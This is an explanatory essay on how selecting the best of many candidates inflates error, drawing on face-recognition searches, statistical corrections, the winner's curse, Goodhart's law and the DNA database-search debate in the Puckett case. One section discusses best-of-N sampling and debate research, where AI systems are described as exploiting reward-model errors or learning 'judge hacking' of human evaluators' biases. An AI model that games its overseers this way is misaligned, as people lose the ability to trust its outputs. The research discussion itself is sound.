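# Why confirming the best result of a huge search is weak verification

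## What it means to confirm the result of a search

Confirming the result of a search means checking whether the top-ranked candidate is the right one. This is harder than checking a candidate picked at random. Suppose a shop camera has filmed a thief. If someone shows a viewer of the film a random stranger and asks whether this is the thief, the viewer will rarely say yes by mistake, since most strangers look nothing like him. If software instead searches several million photographs for the most similar face, the viewer is much more likely to make that mistake, because the software will return a face that resembles the thief's whether or not it is his.

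Parde, Strehle and colleagues (2023), in *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, measured something close to this difference. They showed students pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the students scored 0.969 with frontal photographs when the different-person pairs were unrelated people of the same sex and race and similar age, and 0.874 when those pairs were identical twins. A large enough database will also contain people who look as alike as twins but aren't. In earlier work that the paper describes, researchers used a neural network to measure how alike identical twins look, then ran it on 15,455 people who were not twins. By the network's measure, about 40 percent of them had at least one look-alike as close as the average twin.

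People also do badly on the output of a real search. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight faces most similar to an applicant's. On half of the trials, the experimenters replaced one of these faces with an older photograph of the applicant. Students had to find it or say that it was absent, and for adult faces they got more than half of the trials wrong. In a second experiment, passport officers who used the same kind of system at work did no better. Some of the difficulty had nothing to do with the search. Participants had to compare eight faces rather than one, and the two photographs of the same adult were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But ageing cannot explain why people so often picked somebody when the applicant was absent.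 White and colleagues attributed those errors to the software, which had found more confusable faces than human experimenters had found in the much smaller collections used in earlier studies.

A search makes it harder to judge unfamiliar faces, which people already do worse than they tend to think. Without a search, the average observer errs in 10 to 30 percent of judgments on standard tests, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*.

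### Terms

Here, a *search* is any process that scores many candidates and returns the best-scoring one or few, as when police software compares a shop camera's image of a thief with every mugshot in a state's files. The *search score* is the measure used to rank the candidates, in this case facial similarity. The *top hit* is the highest-scoring candidate, the man whose mugshot is most similar to the image. *Confirmation* is a later check, often by a person, of whether the top hit is correct, such as showing the man's photograph to the shop assistant who saw the thief. The right candidate may not have been in the pool at all. If the thief has no mugshot on file, a system that always returns its best match will return an innocent man.

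The *false acceptance rate* of a check is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. An assistant who says yes to 2 of 100 innocent men has a rate of 2 percent, but that figure means little unless we know how the 100 men were chosen. Face recognition software has a version of this problem. *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that most search algorithms compare the new photograph with every database entry separately. An algorithm that errs once in a million such comparisons will therefore produce a false hit in about one of ten searches of 100,000 people, if the person sought is not among them. Some algorithms instead adjust the highest scores so that the rate of false hits per search stays flat as the database grows.

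The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the candidate is right than if the candidate is wrong. If the assistant says yes to 80 percent of real thieves and to 2 percent of innocent men, her yes has a likelihood ratio of 40. By Bayes' rule, the ratio multiplies the odds, so if the odds of a suspect's guilt were even before her yes, they are 40 to 1 after it. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, similarly says that jurors must infer whether the eyewitness evidence is more likely if the accused pulled the trigger or if someone else did.

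Two checks are *conditionally independent* if, among wrong candidates alone and among right candidates alone, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. A face search and a fingerprint comparison come close. Innocent men who resemble the thief are no more likely than other innocent men to have his fingerprints, and even identical twins have different prints. We have to consider wrong candidates separately because, across all candidates, two good checks will always agree more often than chance, since both track the truth. The problem is a *shared error*, a mistake that the search and the confirmation both tend to make on the same wrong candidates.

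When a person checks the result of a face search by looking at the same two photographs, the two judgments are probably not conditionally independent, though it is unclear how far they depart from independence. Parde and colleagues found that people's similarity ratings and a neural network's scores correlated significantly in six of nine types of image pair, with coefficients from 0.38 to 0.63. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compares 177 people with ten networks and reports agreement about pairs that show the same person but striking disagreement about pairs that show different people. This conflicts with the moderate correlation that Parde and colleagues found on unrelated pairs, and different-person pairs are the ones relevant to false acceptance. Both studies used few images (40 pairs of each type in one, a 20-item test in the other), and neither looked specifically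 at faces that ranked top in a large search.

### Four settings

In a police face search, the candidates are people in a database of mugshots, licence photographs or social media pictures, and the score is similarity to an image of the culprit. An examiner then decides which face on the resulting list, if any, is the culprit's. Even professional examiners err about 30 percent of the time on simulated versions of this task, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. The police may then ask an eyewitness to confirm the choice from a lineup. The usual American photo lineup shows the suspect and five *fillers*, people whom the police know to be innocent, ideally chosen to fit the witness's description. Picking a filler is a relatively harmless error, according to *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness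 identification accuracy?*, because nobody will arrest the filler. But the fillers only fit a verbal description, while a suspect found by a face search is there because his face resembles a picture of the culprit, so an innocent suspect can easily look more like the culprit than any of the fillers. Sometimes someone other than a witness confirms the choice. The defence lawyers' association NACDL (2023) describes the wrongful arrest of Nijeer Parks, in which the detective's only further step was to compare the photograph of the suspect with Parks's mugshot.

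In science, a research group may test thousands of genes for a link with a disease and report the strongest one. The candidates are hypotheses, the score is the strength of the statistical result, and the confirmer is whoever repeats the test on new data, often another laboratory. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, argues for using new data because, among items of equal merit, the highest score goes to the one with the largest error in its favour. He gives the same explanation for why a machine-learning model picked for its validation score does worse than that score suggested on fresh data. New data bring new chance errors, which are unlikely to favour the same gene again. But they don't remove a bias shared by the original study and the replication, such as one caused by a faulty test kit that both laboratories bought from the same supplier.

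*Best-of-N sampling* is a way of getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N candidate answers to the same question, and a *reward model*, trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer, scores them. The system returns the highest-scoring answer, and the user or a reviewer confirms or rejects it. A larger N makes a strong answer more likely to appear, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that it may also make it easier to find answers that score highly because of the reward model's errors. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the process as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If the scores of wrong answers vary more widely than those of right answers, a wrong answer will usually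 win with enough samples, even if right answers score better on average.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined public sets of answers to problems in several fields and found that such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. They also criticize developers for grading reward models on averages over all answers, when best-of-N uses only the highest-scoring one. With 64 samples, that answer has a roughly even chance of coming from the top 1 percent by score. They use half of the data to find a weakness and set a limit on N, and the other half to test whether the limit helps, so that they don't confirm a defect with the same data that suggested it.

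An AI system can also search over arguments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models argue for assigned answers to questions about stories that the judge could not read. In the main comparison, one model wrote 16 versions of an argument and a second picked the one it rated most likely to persuade. The candidates are arguments, the score is predicted persuasiveness, and the confirmer is the judge, a person or another model, who decides which answer to accept. More persuasive models made a language-model judge less accurate when one model argued alone, but more accurate when two argued for opposite answers. This kind of search can therefore mislead or help a judge, depending on whether someone has an equal chance to argue the other side.

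### Three grades of search

The settings differ in how strongly the search favors wrong candidates that can pass confirmation. This effect is weakest when the search chooses from a *fixed pool*, such as a set of mugshots or genes, because the candidates existed before the search and nobody made them to pass a test. A fixed pool contains a limited number of convincing wrong candidates, though larger pools contain more. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that larger face databases tend to produce higher scores because they contain more similar people.

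A *generative search*, which makes new candidates until one scores well, can continue indefinitely. Someone who dislikes the best of 16 answers can ask for a thousand more, and each new answer might be wrong in a way the reward model misses. A high score therefore partly reflects how long the search ran. Testing the reward model beforehand is of limited help, since Gui and colleagues show that no finite set of answers can establish that sampling stays safe beyond the size of that set. For example, a developer who saw steady improvement up to 256 samples would still know little about what happens at 10,000.

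The hardest grade is a *search against the confirmer*, which looks directly for whatever the confirmer will accept. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the selecting model could not check arguments against the story because, like the judge, it could not see the story. It was instructed to pick the arguments the judge would favour. The search score then predicts the confirmation, and conditional independence fails by design, because even among arguments for wrong answers, a high score means that the judge is more likely to say yes. Researchers use the term *judge hacking* for AI systems learning to exploit the biases of human judges, and the term appears in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). As its title indicates, the people in the study corrected themselves through debate, so a judge with biases can still be useful.

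The boundaries between the grades are not sharp. A reward model learns from human ratings, so best-of-N sampling is partly a search for what the human approver will like. Even a software search of a fixed pool of mugshots partly selects for faces that a human checker will accept, to the extent that people and software find the same strangers alike.

### When a yes adds evidence

In all four settings, the confirmer's yes is useful only if it adds evidence beyond the search score. The likelihood ratio measures how much it adds. This is the probability of a yes for a right top hit, divided by the probability of a yes for a wrong top hit with the same score. The shop assistant's 2 percent rate of wrongly accepting innocent men was measured on innocent men in general. Suppose she would accept 40 percent of the innocent men who come top of a face search, and still 80 percent of the guilty ones.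 Her yes then has a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 40, and moves even odds only to 2 to 1. If she accepted every top hit, the ratio would be 1 and her yes would add nothing, however sure she felt. The top hit might still be the thief, since a high similarity score can be strong evidence by itself, but her agreement should not count as additional evidence. Her 2 percent rate applies to the top hit only if, among innocent men, her mistakes are unrelated to the software's.

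## How choosing the best of many results inflates error

A check that rarely errs will still err often if someone applies it often enough. Take again a face-matching program that errs once in a million comparisons, and suppose the police run it on a database of 10 million people, all of them innocent. They should expect ten false hits. If p is the false acceptance rate of a single comparison and N is the number of comparisons, the chance that all N correctly come out negative is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one false hit is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Here the chance of no false hits is about 1 in 22,000.

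The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. If the database contains many pairs of twins, false hits will tend to come together, so a search with no false hits is somewhat more likely, but the expected number is still ten. If the culprit is in the database and the program recognizes him, he is one of about eleven hits.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

Statisticians call this the problem of *multiple comparisons*. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the acceptable risk by N. To keep the chance of any false hit in 10 million comparisons below 5 percent, the police would need a threshold that innocent people pass only 5 times in a billion, which is 200 times stricter than the one above. The correction controls the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of even one false hit, whether or not the comparisons are independent, because the chance that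 at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. But a stricter threshold also rejects more of the right candidates. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) points out that the correction is stricter than it needs to be when the tests are correlated.

*False discovery rate* control is more lenient. A geneticist who tests 10,000 genes may not mind some mistakes on a list of 200 promising ones, so long as most of the list is right. The usual method, from the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the results from strongest to weakest and sets a cutoff so that, averaged over many such studies, no more than a chosen share of the reported genes are false positives. If she chooses 10 percent, she should expect up to about 20 false positives among her 200. That rate applies to the list as a whole,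 so she can infer little from it about any single gene. Genes just above the cutoff are more likely to be false positives than those at the top.

Particle physicists meet the same problem when they look for a new particle of unknown mass. They scan a range of masses for a bump, an excess of events over the known background. The *local* p-value is the chance that background alone would produce a bump this large at that particular mass. The *global* p-value is the chance that it would do so anywhere in the range. The difference between them is called the *look-elsewhere effect*, and their ratio is the *trial factor*. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) gives a quick way to estimate this ratio. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) mentions a search for gamma-ray lines from galaxy clusters with a trial factor of around 300. Background produces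 a bump of 4 sigma (standard deviations) at a given place about once in 32,000 tries. With a trial factor of 300, it would produce one somewhere in the range about once in a hundred.

Physicists also use a slower, more general method. They simulate many experiments that contain only background, run the complete search on each, and count how often the largest bump anywhere is at least as large as the one they saw. They are therefore comparing their top hit with the top hits of searches that had nothing to find. Like Bonferroni, this controls the chance of a false discovery by the search as a whole, but it also accounts for the overlap between neighbouring masses. A police force could do something similar by searching its database for people who are definitely not in it.

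All of these corrections require someone to decide how large the search was. Grosso and colleagues note that a graduate student might count only the masses scanned in one analysis, while the head of the experiment might count hundreds of analyses, so a 3 sigma bump can excite the student but seem unremarkable to the head. Physicists correct for the range of the single analysis and rely on their strict 5 sigma convention (about 1 chance in 3.5 million) to account for the other analyses. A detective who tries four crops of the same image in five databases has also made a larger search than the final list of hits shows. Statisticians have disagreed about whether a DNA match needs a similar correction when it comes from a database.

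This problem does not arise in a second experiment that looks only at the mass where the first one found its bump. The location is fixed in advance, so the local p-value needs no correction for searching many masses.

### How much of the best score is error

So far each comparison has ended in a yes or a no, but most searches rank candidates by a score. We can write the search score as U = V + D, where V is the candidate's true value and D is the error. For a gene, V might be its real effect on a disease and U the effect a study measured.

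Suppose V and D are independent and both follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian is 3.24 on average, so the highest of 1,000 scores is about 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6. Because V and D have the same distribution, each makes up half of any given score on average. The top hit therefore has a true value of about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error.

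| Candidates searched (N) | Expected highest of N standard Gaussians | Expected score of the top hit | Part of the score that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The errors in the scores average zero, and the bias appears only when someone picks the highest score. In Arbuzov's general formula, the expected overestimate is the standard deviation of the error, times √(1 − λ), times the figure in the second column. Here λ is the *reliability* of the score, the share of its variance that comes from true value. In the example, λ is one half. If it were 0.9, with the same spread of true values, the best of 1,000 would be overestimated by only about 0.34.

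Looking up the top hit's score again will give 4.6 again, while a new measurement of the same candidate, with independent error, will give 2.3 on average.

Economists know this as the *winner's curse*. If several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, the highest bidder tends to be the one that overestimated the oil the most. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decisions. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate was unbiased. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average.

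The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by 1 and 0.07 when they differ by 3, compared with 0.22 and zero in the original paper.

Choosing the top result may still be sensible. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions, only expecting too much from them. If someone has to pick one of 1,000 candidates and knows nothing except these scores, the top hit is the right pick, but it would be a mistake to believe its score of 4.6.

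### When a longer search makes the top hit worse

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In the law's selection form, this happens because selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. How much harm this does depends on the error's distribution.

In the Gaussian case the harm is limited. A true value of 2.3 is better than about 99 percent of candidates, and a candidate that scores 4.6 has less than one chance in a thousand of being below average. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) attributes this to how quickly extreme values of a Gaussian become rare. Of the draws more than four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent are more than five above it. A total of 8 is therefore much more likely to come from a true value of 4 and an error of 4 than from an average candidate and an error of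 8. Very high scores come from a high true value combined with a large error, and both increase as the search gets larger.

A larger search can produce a worse top hit if large errors are too common. Suppose that one score in 10,000 also contains a clerical slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, which adds anything from 0 to 1,000. A search of 1,000 candidates usually contains no slip, and the top hit has a true value of about 2.1 on average. A search of a million candidates contains about a hundred slips. The top hit is then almost always the candidate with the largest slip, and its average true value falls to about 0.1, barely better than a random pick.

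Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the error is independent of true value, meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, then the average true value of the candidates that reach the required score falls back to the average of the whole pool as that score rises. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential, as a Gaussian's is, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates rises without limit.

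Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, describe a related pattern in repeated selection. In their model, a person's performance is skill plus noise, and the average skill of those who survive successive rounds can first rise and then fall.

An unreliable score in one region is enough to cause failure, even without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard Gaussian and the score is exactly right for every candidate whose true value is above 1 or below −1. For the mediocre candidates in between, the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2. In a pool of 1,000, the best candidate has a true value and score of about 3.2, but about 40 mediocre candidates outrank it, because nearly 700 candidates are mediocre and some have errors of 4, 5 or 6. As the required score rises, the average true value of the selected candidates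 tends to 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because mediocre candidates near the top of their range need slightly smaller errors to reach that score. Selection still fails, because further searching can't raise the average above 1.

Correlation with true value, the usual way of grading a score, would miss this. The score in this example has a correlation of 0.52 across all candidates. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every candidate, the correlation would be lower, at 0.45, yet the top scorer among 1,000 would have an average true value of about 1.4, compared with about 0.4 in the example. Making the score perfect for the best candidates made the top scorer worse, because they no longer get any lucky errors of their own.

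Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found mostly light tails, but they doubt that the errors are independent of quality. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post objects more strongly to the independence assumption, arguing that a measure usually fails because it works in the ordinary cases people had in mind when they chose it and breaks down elsewhere. This seems right for searches over answers or arguments, where unusual candidates are easy to produce, and it makes the regional failure the more worrying of the two failures. In a fixed database, slips and mislabelled records seem a likelier source of errors.

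### Correcting the winner's score

If we can estimate the spread of true values and the size of the errors, the natural correction is *shrinkage*, which moves each score towards the average of all candidates. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version, in which the corrected value is α × score + (1 − α) × average, where α is the variance of true values divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. In the example with 1,000 candidates, α is one half, so the top score of 4.6 becomes 2.3, which on average equals the top candidate's true value.

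Shrinkage can also change which candidate wins. Suppose that true values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. One candidate scores 4 on a poor test with an error variance of 4, and another scores 2 on a good test with an error variance of 0.25. Shrinkage reduces the first score to 0.8 and the second to 1.6, so the second candidate wins. But the formula assumes Gaussian distributions. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an enormous score is probably due to a large error, and the correct adjustment moves it almost back to the average. Shrinkage can also overcorrect when one candidate really is much better than the rest.

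Another approach leaves the winner's score alone and widens its confidence interval to account for the selection. An ordinary 95 percent interval is too narrow. If ten candidates have the same true value and independent Gaussian errors, the interval around the highest score contains that value only 78 percent of the time, and with 1,000 candidates it practically never does. A Bonferroni correction makes the intervals wide enough that all of them contain their true values at once at least 95 percent of the time. For 1,000 candidates, each interval extends about 4.1 standard errors on each side instead of 2.

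That is wasteful if most candidates never had a chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a *zoom correction* that takes this into account. For each possible set of true values, it allows every candidate's score to differ from its true value by at least half of that candidate's distance from the best. This allowance is so wide for candidates far behind that they use almost none of the permitted 5 percent risk of error, which leaves nearly all of it for the close contenders. The resulting interval is as wide as the ordinary one if the winner is far ahead, and wider if it has many close rivals. It usually extends further below the winner's score than above it, which is consistent with winners tending to be overestimates. The method also works when the candidates' errors are correlated in unknown ways, but it still requires a bound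 on how large each error is likely to be.

The third remedy, *sample splitting*, is closest to what people usually mean by confirmation. A researcher uses half of the data to choose the winner and the other half to measure it. The second measurement is unbiased because its chance errors did not affect the choice.

Splitting the data makes the choice less reliable and the measurement less precise, since each uses only half of the data. If the gap between two options is twice the standard error of their measured difference in the full data, someone using all the data picks the worse option about 2 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for someone using half. *Cross-fitting* recovers some of the precision by repeating the procedure with the halves swapped and averaging the two results.

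### When the correction matters

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared these remedies and several others in simulated experiments, most of them with two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants. The winner's curse was worst when the treatments were nearly tied, the samples small and the outcomes noisy. For an exact tie, the bias falls with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of participants only halves it. Cross-fitting removed the bias best when the treatments were nearly tied. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations or more, the uncorrected estimate did best, because the bias was already small and correcting it only added noise.

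No method was best on every measure. When the only aim was to deploy the better treatment, picking the one with the highest uncorrected average was always best, which fits Gelman's point that the winner's curse is a bias in the estimate.

A large sample doesn't guarantee a small bias. Berman and colleagues also simulated tests modelled on a commercial platform for comparing versions of a web page. Each test had 5,700 visitors, but 82 percent of the versions had no effect and the two best were still nearly tied, typically differing by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The winner's curse grew as the number of versions rose from two to ten.

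Large searches usually produce near-ties for first place. Among 1,000 candidates with Gaussian true values, the best and second best differ by only about 0.3 standard deviations on average. A search for a particular person is different because there is one right answer. If the culprit is in the database and the photographs are good, his score could be so far ahead of the others that the winner's curse hardly matters. But if he isn't in the database, all the candidates are tied, because they are all equally wrong.

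Sample splitting doesn't remove an error that both halves of the data share. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examine programs that decide, for example, which city each refugee should move to. Nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in a different city, so researchers often use a statistical model to predict it. They choose the assignment with the best predicted results and report those predictions as the expected gain. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from such programs, all but two relied on a model in this way.

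Some researchers defend the practice by splitting the data and training a second model to evaluate the choices of the first. Bastani and colleagues show that this can fail even with very accurate models. If both models are too simple in the same way, or both push uncertain predictions towards zero, they overrate the same choices. In a simulation where no assignment could beat a random one, a published method for evaluating refugee placement estimated employment gains of about 60 percent. The real programs may still help, and the team behind one of them has since produced estimates that don't rely on a model's predictions. Such estimates are possible when the original placements were random, because researchers can set aside some of the data, find the refugees who happened to be sent where the program would have sent them, and count how many found work.

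## Whether a database search weakens a DNA match

Police who have no suspect can compare DNA from a crime scene with a database of stored profiles. Lawyers call a match found this way a *cold hit*. Since the 1990s, statisticians have disagreed about whether a cold hit is weaker evidence than the same match with someone the police already suspected. One side treats the search as another case of multiple comparisons and discounts the match according to the size of the search. The other side thinks the search makes the match slightly stronger evidence.

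A DNA profile records which genetic variants a person has at a few places in the genome, called *markers*. The *random match probability*, p, is the chance that an unrelated innocent person would match at every marker tested. With the 13 markers that American laboratories used for many years, p is often so small that the dispute makes little practical difference. The dispute matters more when a sample is old or damaged and the laboratory can read only some of the markers.

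Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010) describes the case of John Puckett, whom police identified through a database search. In 1972 a man sexually assaulted and murdered Diana Sylvester, a nurse in San Francisco. Three decades later, the city's crime laboratory tested sperm from a stored slide. It could identify only five and a half markers, and relied on inconclusive readings for two more. Police compared the result with the profiles of 338,000 convicted sex offenders and violent criminals in California, and only Puckett matched. He was about 70 and had served eight years in prison for rapes in the 1970s, but no other physical evidence linked him to the murder. At his trial in 2008, the jury heard that a random person had a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching, and it convicted him.

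### Arguments for discounting the match

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, proposed the strictest rule in a 1992 report. After a cold hit, the laboratory should test additional markers in both samples, and the jury should hear only how rare those additional markers are. This is a form of sample splitting, since police use some markers to choose the suspect and others to test him. If the search picks out an innocent man because he shares the first set of markers, he is no more likely than other unrelated people to share the second. Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA "Match" Statistics* describes the case of Raymond Easton, whom a search of Britain's database linked to a robbery 170 miles from his home. He matched at six markers, with a random match probability of 1 in 37 million, but he had an alibi, and tests of further markers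 exonerated him.

Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, called the rule too conservative. If each set of markers has a random match probability of one in a million, a random match on both has a probability of one in a trillion, but under the rule the jury would hear only one in a million. A damaged sample may also have no more markers to test. In Puckett's case, testing had destroyed what was left of the sample.

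Police did run a second test, but they retested Puckett rather than the crime sample. He volunteered new DNA, it matched his profile in the database, and they arrested him. The test could have revealed a mislabelled database record but not a coincidental match, because an innocent man who happened to share the killer's markers would also have matched his own profile.

Under the Council's second report, in 1996, the jury could hear about all the markers, but the report recommended multiplying p by n, the number of profiles searched. For Puckett, this gives 338,000 divided by 1.1 million, or about 1 in 3. The report compared a search to tossing several coins at once. If they all land heads on the first try, they are probably biased, but even fair coins will all land heads eventually if someone repeats the experiment often enough. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (Pawitan, 2022)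 makes a similar comparison to a card trick. A magician sets a card aside, a spectator names the ten of diamonds, and that turns out to be the card. Nobody would be impressed if the magician had heard the name first and then looked through the deck for the card.

In 1999 the statistician Anders Stockmarr defended the 1996 rule with a likelihood ratio. He compared the hypothesis that the culprit is in the database with the hypothesis that the culprit isn't. If the culprit is in it, he matches, so the probability of exactly one match is the probability that none of the other n − 1 people match, which is (1 − p)^(n − 1). If the culprit isn't in it, any of the n people could be the one who matches by chance, so the probability of exactly one match is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). The ratio of the first probability to the second is 1/(np). For Puckett that is only 3.25, compared with 1/p, or 1.1 million,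 for a suspect the police found in some other way.

### Arguments that the match is slightly stronger

Balding and Donnelly reply that a court has to decide about one man, not the whole database. If Puckett is innocent, his chance of matching is 1 in 1.1 million no matter how many other people the police test. The search also produced some evidence against him, because it excluded everyone else in the database, any of whom might have left the DNA.

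Their strongest example is a database of everyone on earth. If exactly one person matches and the laboratory made no mistakes, that person must be the source of the DNA. Under the 1996 rule, the match would be worthless, because a search of the whole world was certain to find a match. The rule would also let a defence lawyer weaken a match by demanding searches of more databases, even if none of them produced another match.

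The comparison with multiple testing fails for a related reason. A geneticist who tests 10,000 genes may be testing 10,000 false hypotheses, and failing to find an effect in one gene doesn't make the next one more promising. But somebody left the DNA at the crime scene, so excluding one person makes everyone else slightly more likely to be the source. *Interpretation of DNA evidence as a paradigm for speaker recognition*, a set of lecture slides, gives this as a reason to reject the analogy and adds that each failure to match is also slight evidence that the profile is rare.

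Balding and Donnelly also argue that the order of the evidence shouldn't matter. Suppose an unreliable eyewitness picks out a man, and his DNA then matches. In another case, police find a man through a DNA search, and an equally unreliable eyewitness then picks him out. The two juries have the same evidence. This holds only if the witness's judgment is independent of the match. That is a reasonable assumption as far as appearance goes, because a DNA search, unlike a face search, doesn't select people who look like the culprit. But Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, warn that identifying a suspect first can taint later evidence through suggestion. A witness who knows that the man's DNA matched may be more willing to pick him, which would weaken the witness's evidence but not the DNA evidence.

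### Different hypotheses, same answer

Meester and Sjerps (2003) argued in *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* that the conflict is easier to resolve by looking at the *posterior odds*, the odds after taking the evidence into account. These equal the *prior odds*, the odds before taking the evidence into account, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The two sides use different likelihood ratios because they compare different hypotheses, which also have different prior odds.

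Suppose that, before the search, 10 million people were equally likely to have left the DNA, including all 338,000 in the database. The table below shows three ways to calculate the odds against Puckett.

| Hypotheses compared | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the database, or someone outside it | 338,000 to 9,662,000 | 1/(np) = 3.25 | 1 to 8.8 |
| Puckett, or someone outside the database | 1 to 9,662,000 | 1/p = 1.1 million | 1 to 8.8 |
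| Puckett, or anyone else | 1 to 9,999,999 | 1.14 million | 1 to 8.8 |

Stockmarr's ratio, in the first row, is small, but the prior odds that the database contains the culprit are much higher than the prior odds that Puckett is the culprit. Once Puckett is the only person who matches, the database contains the culprit only if he is the culprit, so the two hypotheses have the same posterior odds. The third row shows the comparison Balding and Donnelly think a court should make. Its ratio is about 3.5 percent larger than 1/p because the search excluded about 3.4 percent of the alternative culprits.

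*DNA database matches: A p versus np problem* (2020), a review, agrees that the approaches are mathematically equivalent. It recommends reporting the ratio that fits the question and is closer to the posterior odds in the case. For example, if the culprit is about as likely as not to be in the database, the prior odds in the first row are even, so 1/(np) equals the posterior odds. Someone who hears 1/p without the tiny prior odds that go with it may badly overestimate the case against the suspect. Combining 1/(np) with the prior odds for a single person underestimates the case, because it counts the size of the database against the evidence twice.

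Pawitan objects that Donnelly and Friedman's formula for the ratio in the third row gives 1/p even for a database of newborns, none of whom could be the culprit. But the prior odds that a newborn is the culprit are zero, so the posterior odds are also zero.

The 1996 report was right that larger databases can produce less reliable matches on average. Slooten and Meester (2017) show in *Forensic identification* that this happens when police add many people who are unlikely to be the culprit. Suppose that p is one in a million and that a database of 100,000 violent offenders has a 30 percent chance of containing the culprit. If exactly one person matches, the probability that he is the culprit is 81 percent. Now suppose the police add 900,000 people with minor convictions, which raises the chance that the database contains the culprit to only 35 percent. The probability that a single matching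 person is the culprit falls to 35 percent. If he is one of the original offenders, however, the probability is 82 percent, slightly higher than before. If he is one of the people added, it is about 8 percent, because there was so little reason to suspect him before the search.

### What the match proved about Puckett

Odds of 1 to 8.8 give a probability of about 10 percent that Puckett left the DNA. Among 10 million people, about nine would match by coincidence, in addition to the person who left the DNA. Without further evidence, someone who matches is therefore one of about ten equally likely sources. If police had picked Puckett at random and tested only him, the probability that he was the source would have been 9.9 percent. After the search it is 10.2 percent, because nobody else among the 338,000 matched.

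So the search affects the result much less than other evidence does. If independent evidence had narrowed the field to 1,000 people including Puckett, the same match would have raised the probability to 99.9 percent, with or without a search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) also distinguishes the strength of a match from the strength of the whole case. A cold hit can be slightly stronger evidence than an ordinary match and still leave a much weaker overall case, because police who already had a suspect usually had some reason to suspect him.

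Ten percent isn't a realistic estimate of the probability that Puckett was guilty, because the 10 million people were not equally likely culprits. Puckett had a record of sexual violence, and three women testified at the trial about his earlier attacks. If there was an even chance that the culprit was one of the convicted offenders in the database, and each of them was equally likely, the probability that Puckett left the DNA rises to 76 percent. But an earlier suspect, Robert Baker, who died in 1978, had attacked a woman four blocks away two weeks before the murder. Police found a parking ticket in his van with blood of Sylvester's type on it, but the ticket had gone missing by the time Puckett's lawyers wanted to test it. If Baker had seemed as likely to be guilty before the DNA test as everyone else put together, the original 10 percent would fall to about 5 percent.

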